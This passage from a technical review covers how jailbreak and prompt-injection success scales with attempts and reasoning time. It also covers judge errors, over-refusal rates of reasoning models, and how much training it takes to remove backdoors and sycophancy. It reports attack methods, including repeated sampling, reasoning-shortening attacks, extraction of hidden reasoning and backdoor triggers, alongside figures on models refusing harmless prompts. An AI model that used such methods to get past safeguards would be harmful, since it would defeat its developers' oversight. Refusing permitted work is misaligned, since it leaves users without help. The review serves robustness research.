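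*Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024) proposes an alternative to the power law. Its formula gives each possible task a starting probability and updates it by Bayes' rule with every example. On small models trained on synthetic text, the two formulas fitted complete curves about equally well, with normalised errors of 0.028 for the Bayesian formula and 0.027 for the power law. When the researchers fitted only the first 5% of each curve and forecast the rest, the errors were 0.049 for the Bayesian formula and 0.062 for the power law. In Llama 3.1 8B, post-training lowered the starting probability of harmful behaviour but did not make it harder for examples to bring that behaviour back, which agrees with the Claude result.

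### Why a power law appears

If each attempt at a request has an independent chance p of success, the probability that all k attempts fail is (1−p)^k, which falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. With p = 1%, this probability is 37% after 100 attempts and 0.004% after 1,000. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) plotted the HarmBench requests individually and found that each followed an exponential. The power law appears only in the average across requests, because p varies between them.

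As with accuracy over repeated tries, the average ASR on a single attempt doesn't show how much the probability of success, p, varies between requests. An ASR of 5% on one attempt would rise to 99.4% after 100 attempts if every request had the same p, but would stay at 5% if attacks always succeeded on the same 5% of requests and never on the others.

The beta distribution is a standard description of how a probability varies. Its density is proportional to p^(a−1)·(1−p)^(b−1), and if a is below 1, many requests have a p close to zero. The average surviving share is the survival probability multiplied by this density and integrated over p from 0 to 1:

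S(k) = ∫ (1−p)^k · p^(a−1)·(1−p)^(b−1) dp / B(a, b) = B(a, b+k) / B(a, b)

Dividing by the beta function B(a, b) makes the density integrate to 1. The factor (1−p)^k only raises the exponent of (1−p) from b−1 to b+k−1, so the integral is another beta function, B(a, b+k). For large k, the ratio B(a, b+k)/B(a, b) is close to a constant times k^(−a).

A more intuitive argument gives the same answer. After k attempts, the attack has succeeded on most requests with p well above 1/k and failed on most with p well below 1/k. When p is small, its density is roughly proportional to p^(a−1), so the share of requests with p below 1/k is roughly proportional to k^(−a).

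For example, suppose a is 0.3 and 40% of requests have still not succeeded after 100 attempts. After 10,000 attempts, that share is 40% × (100/10,000)^0.3, or about 10%. Every tenfold increase in attempts halves it, so it reaches 5% after about 100,000. The formula in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* uses −ln(ASR) instead of this share, but the two are nearly equal when the ASR is high. At an ASR of 90%, −ln(ASR) is 0.105 and the share is 0.10.

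Schaeffer and colleagues proved that a power law doesn't require a beta distribution. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent a appears if and only if the density near zero behaves like p^(a−1), so only the hardest requests determine the exponent. This explains why Llama 3 8B was an exception in the earlier data. Every request to it succeeded within the allowed attempts, so there was no tail of very hard requests, and the ASR rose faster than any power law.

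### Forecasting from a small test

The simplest way to forecast attack success is to estimate each request's success rate per attempt, p, from a small test, then use (1−p)^k as the probability that all k attempts fail. This method is unreliable for the hardest requests. If a request fails 100 times in a row, its estimated p is zero and the forecast is that it will never succeed, although its true p could be as high as 3%.

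Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, instead fitted a beta distribution to the counts of successes on all the requests together, which allows for small chances that the test missed. They then extended the measured surviving share from n attempts to N:

surviving share at N = surviving share at n × (n/N)^a

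Researchers used 100 attempts per request to forecast the attack success rate (ASR) at 1,000 attempts, for 12 combinations of attack, model and judge. The forecasts were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. In six of the combinations the actual ASR was above 97%, which makes a large error less likely. In the other six, the average error was 2.5 points, compared with 17.3 for the simpler method, so the improvement isn't limited to cases where nearly every attack succeeds.

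They also found that the number of attempts can change which attack looks stronger. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower ASR than another on a single attempt but overtook it within 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, its ASR was 93%, compared with 75% for the other attack under the same judge.

Fitting a straight line to the logarithms is less reliable. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the ASRs at 10, 20 and 50 attempts come from the same data, so they are not independent, and that they are not equally precise. The early attempts may also follow a different slope from the later ones. In their tests, straight-line fits to small samples often forecast success rates above 100%. They got better forecasts by using a beta fit and making most of their attempts on the requests that had succeeded least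 often.

All these formulas assume that enough attempts will break any request. But some requests may have a per-attempt success probability p of exactly zero, perhaps because the model doesn't know the answer, and the surviving share can't fall below the share of those requests. Suppose that 40% of requests survive 100 attempts, made up of 5% that can never break and 35% that shrink as a power law with a = 0.3. After 10,000 attempts, about 14% survive, compared with 10% under the plain power law. After a million, about 7% survive, almost three times the 2.5% that the plain power law gives.

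A test of 100 attempts per request can't show whether some requests never break. If each attempt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, there is a 99% chance that all 100 will fail, so the request looks almost the same as one that can never break. Kazdan and colleagues checked their forecasts against 10,000 attempts per request, and even they could not measure chances much below 1 in 10,000.

### An exponent that changes

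Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, a paper from September, argues that the exponent isn't constant. The paper defines each request's barrier as E = −ln p, so harder requests have higher barriers, and assumes that the barriers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. (The full model has five parameters, because it also covers attackers who draw several replies to the same prompt.)

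The table gives Biroli's estimates for five models and converts them into chances per attempt. A "hard" request here is two standard deviations harder than average.

| Model | μ | σ | Chance per attempt, typical request | Chance per attempt, hard request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before post-training | 0.72 | 0.32 | 49% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.75 | 1.89 | 6.4% | 0.15% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.03 | 0.69 | 4.8% | 1.2% |
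| Qwen2.5-3B | 3.07 | 0.55 | 4.6% | 1.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.40 | 1.76 | 1.2% | 0.04% |

Llama and Gemma appear similarly resistant to attack on typical requests, but on hard ones an attacker would need about 80 attempts on average to succeed against Gemma and almost 700 against Llama.

Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack to suit each model, so these estimates can't be used to rank the models by safety. When he tried six strengths on Qwen2.5-3B, μ ranged from about 3 to 6.8. But he used the same strength on both versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so the fall from 49% to 1.2% is a reasonable measure of the effect of post-training.

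If barriers follow a normal distribution, extremely hard requests are rarer than under a beta distribution, and the exponent rises with the number of attempts. For Qwen2.5-7B, the measured exponent rose from 0.33 at 30 attempts to 0.89 at 3,000. A power law fitted to early attempts would then underestimate later attack success, which may be why the forecasts in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* were too low for the most vulnerable models.

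Biroli fitted his curve and the beta curve to data from at most 100 attempts and tested them on up to 10,000. For the two Qwen chat models, his forecasts of the surviving share were off by a factor of about 1.2 on average, and the beta forecasts were off by factors of 1.6 and 1.9. All the models were small and open, so nobody yet knows whether the exponent drifts in the same way for the leading models.

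The size of the test set also affects the curve. After enough attempts, the hardest of the 400 requests accounts for nearly all of the remaining chance that the model resists every attempt, and the measured curve follows the exponential curve for that request alone. For Qwen2.5-3B, this change came at around 100 attempts. Other researchers had reported a switch from a power law to exponential growth as a property of the models, but Biroli attributes it to test sets that are too small.

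### Judge errors over thousands of attempts

Over thousands of attempts, even a judge that rarely makes mistakes can greatly inflate the measured success rate, because wrongly flagging one harmless reply is enough to count the attack on a request as successful. Biroli labelled 500 of Qwen2.5-3B's replies by hand and estimated that only 14% of the replies flagged by the main judge were harmful. For a stricter judge, the figure was 79%.

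On the 20 hardest requests, the main judge wrongly flagged about 1.4% of replies as harmful. At that rate, a request that never produces a harmful reply has a 76% chance of being counted as broken after 100 attempts, and is almost certain to be after 1,000. By the main judge's labels, all 400 requests were broken within 10,000 attempts, but 39 remained unbroken when both judges had to flag a reply for it to count.

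The labels change the level of the curve much more than its shape. When both judges had to agree, Biroli's forecasts of the surviving share were off by about 5% on average. A developer could therefore accurately forecast a number that mostly reflects the judge's mistakes.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) describes a similar problem. Repeatedly sending the same unaltered requests gave an apparent success rate of 100% when responses were checked only for refusal phrases. The rate was 50% when a language model judged the responses, and 42% in an informal manual review.

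### Rare failures across many users

Developers also have to consider harmful replies that appear only because millions of people use a model, even if each person asks once. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate this risk from a small test. The method measures the probability p of an unwanted reply to each test query, which can be above zero even if the reply never appears in the test. It then calculates a score, −ln(−ln p), for each of the ten queries with the highest probabilities.

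Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare events such as record floods, suggests that among the riskiest queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line to a share of one in n gives the score to expect for the riskiest of n queries. Equivalently, −ln p for the riskiest query falls as a power law in n.

If the riskiest query in 100 has a p of 0.01% and the riskiest in 1,000 has a p of 0.1%, then −ln p falls from 9.2 to 6.9, which is 0.75 times its earlier value. Multiplying by 0.75 again for each of the next two tenfold increases in queries gives 3.9, so the riskiest query in 100,000 should have a p of about 2%.

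Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, using Claude models. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that assumed normally distributed scores. The forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual value 72% of the time. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of at least 3,000 on average.

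Those errors look worse than they are, because most of the probabilities were for one exact reply and were tiny. In a smaller experiment, the researchers counted any reply containing a key piece of information, and the average error fell to a factor of 1.5. The direction of the errors is also fairly reassuring, since the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

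Small risks can add up over many queries. If each of 100,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one harmful reply is 63%. The researchers forecast this combined risk for up to 500,000 queries. Forecasts made from tests of 1,000 queries were off by a factor of 20 on average, so they are useful for little more than comparing orders of magnitude. Popular models receive billions of queries a day, far more than the number for which anyone has checked such forecasts.

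The method also assumes that future queries resemble the test queries, so it doesn't account for attackers who change their approach when one fails. The beta fits have the same limitation, because they assume that every attempt at a request has the same p. Panfilov's attackers violated that assumption by reading each reply and adjusting the next attempt.

### Using the curve for a known model

Researchers have checked these fits at 10 or 100 times the effort used in the fit, which is a better test than most robustness fits have passed. The checks show that a developer can measure a model briefly and estimate its risk under much heavier use, but the extra data came from the same models as the original fits.

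Such an estimate can guide decisions about access. In the example with a = 0.3, blocking attackers after 100 attempts instead of 10,000 would raise the surviving share from 10% to 40%, provided that they couldn't continue from new accounts. The estimate needs updating whenever the attack changes, because Feng and colleagues fitted their values to one combination of attack, model, judge and requests.

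The formulas can't predict the curve for the next model, because they don't give a or μ as a function of size or training compute. Biroli's σ is 0.55 for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen chat model, 1.76 for the 7-billion one and 0.69 for the 9-billion Gemma, so there is no trend with size to extrapolate. Hughes and colleagues did find that mostly the same requests were hardest for different models, with rank correlations typically between 0.6 and 0.8, but the number of attempts needed to break a given request varied widely between models.

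Research on in-context examples comes closest to forecasting attack success on a new model, because Anil and colleagues fitted curves for several model sizes from one family and found that the exponent rose with size. They also fitted formulas for in-context learning in general that combine model size with the number of examples. A developer could use the same approach on its own small models to estimate how many examples an attack on a larger one would need, though a change in safety training would shift the curve.

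## More reasoning time and resistance to attack

The defender can also use more compute by letting a reasoning model reason for longer before it answers. Inference-time compute is the computation a trained model uses to answer a request. A developer can increase it by choosing a higher effort setting or allowing more reasoning tokens. The model's parameters and safety training stay the same at every setting, so comparing settings shows the effect of compute more clearly than comparing models of different sizes.

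Accuracy often rises with reasoning time. In *Sanzaru* (2026), a test of teamwork between AI agents, Qwen-3.8-Flash succeeded in 20.4% of episodes without reasoning, 30.6% with up to 4,096 reasoning tokens, and 59.7% with no limit. But according to a survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy often rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer.

### OpenAI's tests of o1

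In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether robustness also rises with more reasoning time. They used OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against the attacks, and varied the attacker's resources and the model's reasoning time separately.

Most of the tasks had a clear rule. In one, the model received a mathematics problem and had to ignore a block of text controlled by the attacker, who tried to make it answer 42, the correct answer plus one, or seven times the correct answer. In another, the model answered a question from a web page containing the attacker's instructions. Depending on the attack, the attacker could use a longer prompt, more attempts (up to 25), more optimisation steps using the model's internals, or more instructions on the page.

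On the mathematics problems, the success rate of attacks with many in-context examples fell towards zero as reasoning increased, whatever the length of the attacker's prompt. On the web pages, the attack success rate reached zero in most settings. But when the attacker tried to make the model answer with seven times the correct value, the attack failed at very low compute, worked more often as compute increased, then failed again. The researchers think the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instruction. Fitting a curve only to the lowest compute settings would therefore have predicted a rise in attack success.

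Forty human red-teamers also attacked o1-preview at five reasoning levels, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each level's prompts on the other four.

| Measure | Level 1 (least reasoning) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most reasoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
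| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

As a crude forecasting test, a straight line through the first four levels predicts 18.2 attempts at level 5, which is closer to the actual 22.6 than level 4's 15.9. For the reused prompts, a line through the log-odds predicts 15%, which is less accurate than repeating level 4's 20%, almost exactly the actual figure. The reused prompts also favour the higher levels, because every prompt tried at level 5 came from a level with less reasoning.

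### Clear rules and unclear policies

More reasoning did not help much when an attacking language model could reword harmful requests freely. The attacker succeeded within a few attempts at every reasoning level. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to the ambiguity of the task. In a related test, for example, the judge counted a model's general account of how people have plagiarised academic work as harmful, but the researchers saw nothing illegal in it.

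More reasoning time helps a model apply a clear rule correctly, but it can't settle what an unclear rule was meant to forbid. For example, a model told to ignore a block of text can use its reasoning to notice that an instruction came from that block. But if its developer hasn't decided whether general information about plagiarism is acceptable, more reasoning can't lead the model to the correct decision, because the developer hasn't defined one.

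Ambiguity can also set a minimum for the measured attack success rate (ASR). Suppose an attacker can reword 15% of requests so that the model's policy permits an answer but the evaluator still counts it as harmful. A model that applied its policy perfectly would then have an ASR of 15%, however long it reasoned.

Some harmful requests are unambiguous, though. Zaremba and colleagues also applied 35 known jailbreaks to 60 requests that broke OpenAI's policies, and resistance rose almost steadily with reasoning time. The fixed jailbreaks probably left the original request recognisable, whereas the attacking model could change the request until answering it was arguably allowed.

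Reasoning can also help when the harm is clear but hard to find. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested requests whose harmful aim is apparent only when a model combines several pieces of text. With no surrounding text, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b responded safely 72% of the time at low reasoning effort, 91% at medium and 92% at high. With the pieces scattered through a text of 64,000 tokens, the rates were 12%, 40% and 63%.

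The smaller gpt-oss-20b often failed at low reasoning effort because it didn't recognise the combined request as harmful. In texts of 16,000 tokens, this happened in 72.7% of its responses at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. A response counted as safe unless the judge gave it the maximum harm score, so some "safe" responses may have been partly harmful.

### Open models and visible reasoning

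In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) extended OpenAI's work to 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, including versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3. They varied the reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens by cutting the reasoning short or prompting the model to continue. The table shows the approximate share of attacks that three of the models resisted.

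| Attack | Model | Text checked | 100 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B | Final answer | 35% | 75% |
| Extracting a secret from the prompt | QwQ-32B | Final answer | 60% | 80% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B | Final answer | 70% | 70% |
| Prompt injection | R1-Qwen-14B | Reasoning | 90% | below 20% |

The results for final answers agree with OpenAI's. Longer reasoning helped the models obey prompts that told them to ignore other instructions or protect a secret, but it made little difference to how they responded to harmful requests.

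The last row shows the opposite trend. Many open models display their reasoning, so Wu and colleagues also checked it for unsafe text, whatever the final answer was. Longer reasoning made all three kinds of attack more successful by this measure. For harmful requests, robustness fell by 20% to 40%. The researchers call this an inverse scaling law.

This result is partly a consequence of how the score is defined. Once a model has written a secret in its reasoning, later text cannot remove it, so continuing the same reasoning can never improve the score. The size of the drop is still informative, but its importance depends on the attacker's goal. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, whereas an attacker using prompt injection usually wants to change the final answer or make an agent act, so an unsafe sentence in the reasoning may do no harm.

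### A small risk in every token

Wu and colleagues explain the inverse trend with a simple probability argument. If each reasoning token has an independent chance p of being unsafe, the chance that L tokens include at least one unsafe token is

1 − (1 − p)^L

This is the formula for repeated attempts, with tokens instead of attempts. If p is 1 in 10,000, the chance is 1% for 100 tokens, about 10% for 1,000 and 80% for 16,000.

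The formula correctly predicts that robustness falls with more reasoning, but extrapolating from 100 tokens overstates the drop. R1-Qwen-14B resisted about 90% of injections at 100 tokens, which implies a risk per token, p, of about 1 in 950. At that rate, its robustness would fall to 19% by 1,600 tokens and almost zero by 16,000. The actual figure at 16,000 was just under 20%, which implies an average risk per token of about 1 in 10,000.

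The risk therefore can't be the same for every token and prompt. The most vulnerable prompts probably fail early, so those that remain are more resistant, much as the most easily broken requests fail first under repeated attempts. Some models may also stop producing relevant new text long before they reach the budget.

Hiding the reasoning doesn't remove the risk if a model can use tools while it reasons. In a test with simulated tools, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness against unsafe tool calls fell from 100% to about 87% as its reasoning budget rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. Attackers can also sometimes extract hidden reasoning. Wu and colleagues cite a public competition in which contestants got both o1-preview and o1-mini to reveal their reasoning at least 10 times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

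### Over-refusal as reasoning lengthens

A lower ASR could also mean that longer reasoning makes a model refuse more prompts in general, including harmless ones. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026) tested this in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* with 2,500 harmful prompts and 2,885 harmless ones, chosen to be difficult. The table shows their results at each model's normal reasoning length, with d′ and c calculated from the published rates as in the refusal audit.

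| Model | ASR | Over-refusal | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.9% | 6.0% | 0.43 | 1.34 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think | 70.6% | 21.2% | 0.26 | 0.67 |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 47.3% | 38.5% | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 26.5% | 44.9% | 0.76 | −0.25 |

The models differed much more in their threshold for refusing (c) than in their ability to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones (d′). Longer reasoning also mostly moved the threshold. With more reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B answered fewer harmful prompts but refused more harmless ones, while the other three models tended to comply more with both. Forcing the models to reason past their normal stopping point made little further difference.

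Ri and colleagues found that they could largely predict whether a model would refuse or comply before any reasoning appeared. A simple classifier trained on a model's internal state at the first reasoning token separated later refusals from later compliance, scoring 0.84 to 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Once a model had written about 20% of its reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. This could explain why Wu and colleagues saw little effect on harmful requests.

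These results also weaken the evidence from the gpt-oss models in Fu's study. In Ri's tests, GPT-OSS-20B became more cautious about everything, so some of its improvement at finding scattered harmful requests may come from refusing more readily.

### Prompt injection in agents

Reasoning seems to have more influence when an agent must choose between its user's instructions and an attacker's. *The Window Is in the Reasoning* (2026) measured how much of the variation in an agent's response was already settled by the time the agent read the attacker's instructions. Turning reasoning on lowered this share by 0.24 (on a scale from 0 to 1), with an interval of 0.09 to 0.46.

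Reasoning can help either the attacker or the defender. *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection* (2026) found that attacks on Qwen-Flash succeeded more often with reasoning turned on in nearly every setting. For one attack on a banking agent, the success rate rose from 33% to 66%. The paper suggests that reasoning made the model better at carrying out the attacker's goal but no better at detecting the attack.

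Anthropic's models show smaller differences. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a summary of the company's tests, reports that Sonnet 4.6 operating a computer had an attack success rate of 12.0% with extended reasoning and 14.4% with standard settings. VentureBeat reported a rate of 0.5% with reasoning on and zero with it off for Opus 4.8 controlling a browser with extra safeguards.

*Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) found that turning reasoning on made every model it tested worse at detecting attacks on other systems. However, the models had only small reasoning budgets (1,024 tokens or a low effort setting), so longer reasoning might have a different effect.

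### Why images are harder

Reasoning helped OpenAI's vision model much less against altered images, where the attack success rate fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest compute shown. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Get RICH or Die Scaling*, propose that reasoning protects a model only if the model can already interpret the attacked input reasonably well. If an alteration makes the model mistake a beetle for something else, the model starts its reasoning from the wrong evidence, however long it reasons.

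They tested three versions of LLaVA, a model that takes images and text, with different amounts of adversarial training. They first increased compute by repeating a protective instruction in the prompt. With five repetitions, the average number of steps a strong attack needed rose from 6.2 to 7.4 for the version without adversarial training, and from 25.4 to 63.2 for the most heavily trained one.

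Written-out reasoning gave less decisive results. On 200 attacked images, it raised accuracy by 6.5 points for the version without adversarial training, and by 9.5 and 11 points for the other two. Only the gains for those two met the researchers' significance threshold, but 200 images are too few to show that a gain of 9.5 points is larger than one of 6.5. The experiment with repeated instructions is better evidence that extra compute helps robust models more. If reasoning also helps robust models more, a curve fitted to one model would not apply to a model with different adversarial training.

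### What a forecast has to hold fixed

A forecaster first has to specify the threat model, meaning what the attacker can see and change and what counts as success. R1-Qwen-14B's falling curve applies to unsafe text in visible reasoning, so it can't be used to forecast unsafe final answers. Attack success also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 prompt-injection attempts in a coding environment, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface with extended reasoning.

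Predicting robustness from reasoning time also requires the attack to stay the same. Higher reasoning effort helped the gpt-oss models find scattered harmful requests, but *Strong but Brittle* (2025) found that it made no real difference to attacks aimed at the reasoning itself. Zaremba and colleagues also describe an attack that makes a model reason less, which worked well on o1-mini. Such an attack can move a model to a less robust point on its curve of robustness against reasoning time.

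The task needs a clear rule and a judge that applies the same rule as the model. On the same benchmark of harmful requests, Qwen3-8B complied about 30% of the time in Wu's tests and 51.5% in Ri's. The two groups used different judges and settings, so a curve fitted to one group's results would not be useful for predicting the other's.

A higher token limit doesn't always produce more reasoning, so it can be a poor measure of reasoning time. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), a study of cognitive biases, raising the limit widened the range of reasoning lengths for Claude but not for DeepSeek-R1 or Qwen3. None of the three models became reliably less biased as reasoning lengthened.

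Zaremba and colleagues found that, at every reasoning level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than in typical cases. Confusing inputs may both lengthen the reasoning and make an attack more likely to succeed, so a forecaster should compare average reasoning lengths at different settings instead of the lengths of individual responses.

Fu's results for gpt-oss-20b illustrate how such a forecast could work. With 16,000-token texts, the model's reasoning averaged 311 characters at low effort, 1,949 at medium and 3,884 at high, and 7%, 60% and 76% of its responses were safe. A straight line through the low- and medium-effort results, plotting the log-odds of a safe response against the logarithm of reasoning length, predicts 82% at high effort. That is 6 percentage points too high, but assuming no change from medium effort would have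 given a forecast 16 points too low. This check covers only one model and one doubling of reasoning length, and it doesn't measure how many more harmless requests the model would refuse.

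## How much safety training larger models need

A developer can also set one robustness score that every model must reach and predict how much safety training that will take, rather than predict how robust a model will be.

### The effort exponent

Jeremy Canale proposes a formula for this effort in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, a paper from October 2026:

B(N) = a·N^α

N is the model's size, and B is the amount of training data or compute needed to reduce one type of failure to a fixed rate. The coefficient a sets the scale of B, and the effort exponent α sets how quickly B grows with N. Both a and α depend on the type of failure and the training method.

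If a developer's budget grows in proportion to model size, safety training uses a share of it equal to B(N)/N, or a·N^(α−1). As models grow, this share falls if α is below 1, stays the same if α is 1, and rises if α is above 1. The table starts with a model that needs 1% of its budget for safety training and shows what a model 100 times larger would need.

| α | Effort, compared with the smaller model | Share of the larger model's budget |
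|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 16 times | 0.16% |
| 1 | 100 times | 1% |
| 1.2 | 251 times | 2.5% |

An exponent between 0 and 1 therefore means that safety training gets more expensive but takes up a smaller share of the budget.

The dividing line is 1 only if the safety budget grows in proportion to model size. A developer that trains on 20 tokens per parameter uses compute proportional to the square of model size, because the amount of text grows with the model. If it reserves a fixed share of that compute for safety, the dividing line is 2.

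A model could meet a limit on harmful compliance by refusing everything, so Canale's protocol also limits the over-refusal rate and the loss of capability. Suppose a small model needs 1,000 examples to meet all three limits, and a model 100 times larger needs 4,000. The exponent relating the number of examples to model size is then ln 4/ln 100, or 0.30. Without the limit on over-refusal, both models might pass after 100 examples, and the exponent would be 0.

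### Adversarial training of Pythia classifiers

Canale first estimated α from the data that Howe and colleagues released on their adversarially trained text classifiers. He preregistered the analysis, publicly fixing his method and decision rule before looking at the outcomes. The target was that GCG with 128 iterations would succeed in at most 10% of attacks on the Spam task, while accuracy on clean text fell by no more than 2 points. The data covered eight sizes of Pythia model, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, with two training runs each.

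All 16 runs reached the target. The compute they needed grew with model size as N^0.60, with a 95% interval for the exponent of 0.42 to 0.78, while the number of training examples they needed fell as N^−0.42. Every Pythia model was originally trained on the same amount of text, so an exponent below 1 means that safety training takes a smaller share of original training compute as models grow. That share fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

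Canale also fitted the curve without the largest model size and used it to forecast how much safety training that size would need. Both actual amounts were inside the 95% prediction interval, but this was an easy test. The amounts typically differed from the curve by a factor of about 1.8, so the interval must span at least a tenfold range. The largest model is only about twice the size of the next one, and the curve predicts that it needs about 50% more safety training, so a forecast of no change would probably have passed too.

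The exponent may also be too low. Howe and colleagues trained the smallest model for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, strengthening the attack over the rounds. Small models therefore spent longer on weak attacks, which probably inflated the amount of training they seemed to need. The four smallest sizes had the same number of rounds, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the full exponent is too low.

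On the other three tasks, the exponent was between 0.35 and 0.49. When the models trained against random tokens instead of GCG, none of them reached the target with any amount of training the researchers tried, and their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. A developer that changes its training method therefore can't assume that the old exponent still applies.

### Four corrections on Qwen models

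In a second preregistered study, Canale trained language models himself. He used seven sizes of Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, and corrected three types of failure in the versions without post-training. For a fourth type, he planted a backdoor in post-trained models of up to 14 billion parameters. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular trigger.

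He trained models of every size with the same recipe, which adds a small trainable part to the model and leaves the original parameters unchanged. He then counted the examples each model needed to reach the target without losing more than 2 points on MMLU. The compute per example is proportional to N, so the exponent for compute is the exponent for examples plus 1.

The table shows the exponents for compute. Its intervals are wider than ordinary 95% intervals because they are adjusted for five analyses. Under the preregistered rule, effort counts as growing more slowly than size only if the whole interval is below 0.9.

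| Type of failure | Target rate | Exponent | Interval | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness: choosing a false answer | 10% | −0.05 | −0.58 to 0.33 | Slower than size |
| Stated dispositions: choosing a power-seeking or similarly risky answer | 5% | 0.48 | 0.30 to 0.65 | Slower than size |
| Sycophancy: agreeing with a view the user has stated | 55% | 0.89 | 0.52 to 1.27 | Undetermined |
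| Backdoor, developer knows the trigger | 10% | 1.01 | −0.15 to 2.17 | Undetermined |
| Backdoor, developer doesn't know the trigger | 10% | No estimate | None | Undetermined |

The ordinary 95% intervals are −0.39 to 0.22 for truthfulness and 0.36 to 0.60 for dispositions. Correcting false answers took roughly the same compute at every size. For dispositions, the fit implies that the largest model needed about 11 times as much compute as the smallest, although it has 144 times as many parameters.

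Much of the truthfulness result comes from differences in the models' starting rates. Before the correction, the smallest model chose false answers 53% of the time and the largest 12%, so the largest was already close to the 10% target. When Canale instead measured the training needed to halve each model's starting rate, the exponent rose to 0.57, with an interval of 0.10 to 1.00. The same check barely changed the exponent for dispositions, where all sizes had started between 37% and 48%.

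The sycophancy results depended heavily on one training run. The only preregistered run at 72 billion parameters needed 2,048 to 4,096 examples, far more than results from smaller models had suggested. Canale later added two runs at that size that needed only 128 to 256 examples, and the exponent fell to 0.83. Before this training, sycophancy rose from 61% in the smallest model to 96% in the largest, so a failure can become more common in larger models without becoming much harder to correct.

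When the training examples included the trigger, 128 to 256 of them were enough to remove the backdoor at every model size. When they didn't, the backdoor survived 4,096 examples at four of the five sizes. Whether the developer knew about the failure mattered far more than the size of the model, and the exponent doesn't include the work needed to find out about it.

Canale repeated the truthfulness and disposition analyses on Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and got exponents of −0.53 and 0.30. The disposition result depends on the smallest model, which never met the target because it lost too much capability during training. Without that model the exponent is 0.85, with a 95% interval of 0.52 to 1.20, so effort may have grown in proportion to model size.

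### How far the exponents can be trusted

One author ran these studies, using one training method for each type of failure in the Qwen models. Every test except the backdoor one offered two answers to choose from, so the models may partly have learned the test format. None of the tests measured harmful compliance or over-refusal. Canale tried a jailbreak test during development but dropped it before registering the study. The effort figures exclude evaluation, which took 45% to 71% of the computing time for models of 3 billion parameters or more.

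The exponents also seem to rise with model size. For dispositions, α is 0.48 over the whole range but 0.71 from 3 billion parameters upwards, and a curved fit puts it at 0.99 for a 72-billion-parameter model (interval 0.63 to 1.33). For truthfulness, the curved fit gives 1.15 at that size, but the interval is very wide (0.04 to 2.34). A developer planning a larger model shouldn't assume that the share of its budget needed for safety training will keep falling.

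Other research suggests that exponents won't transfer well between methods or model families. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard direct preference optimisation (DPO) with a version that introduces training data in stages. The staged version's safety advantage grew with model size across three Qwen3 models, so the two methods would have different effort exponents. On Qwen3-8B, the staged version reduced harmful responses to 24.4% using half the data, compared with 58.5% for standard DPO using all of it.

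*Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) covers a different safety tool, small classifiers that read a model's internal signals. On the same task, the fitted exponent for model size ranged from 0.11 in the Ministral-3 family to 0.64 in Qwen3.5.

The amount of data is also an imperfect measure of effort. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), AI agents devised about 1,600 training methods to correct various failures. Their methods for reducing hallucination used roughly ten times as many examples as those for social bias. Among methods for the same failure, however, those that used more data generally didn't score better. The methods differed in other ways too, so adding data to a given method might still help.

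### Why small models can give too low an exponent

One possible reason for the rising exponents is that a category such as "dispositions" mixes several types of failure, each with its own exponent. In this invented example, the total effort for two types is

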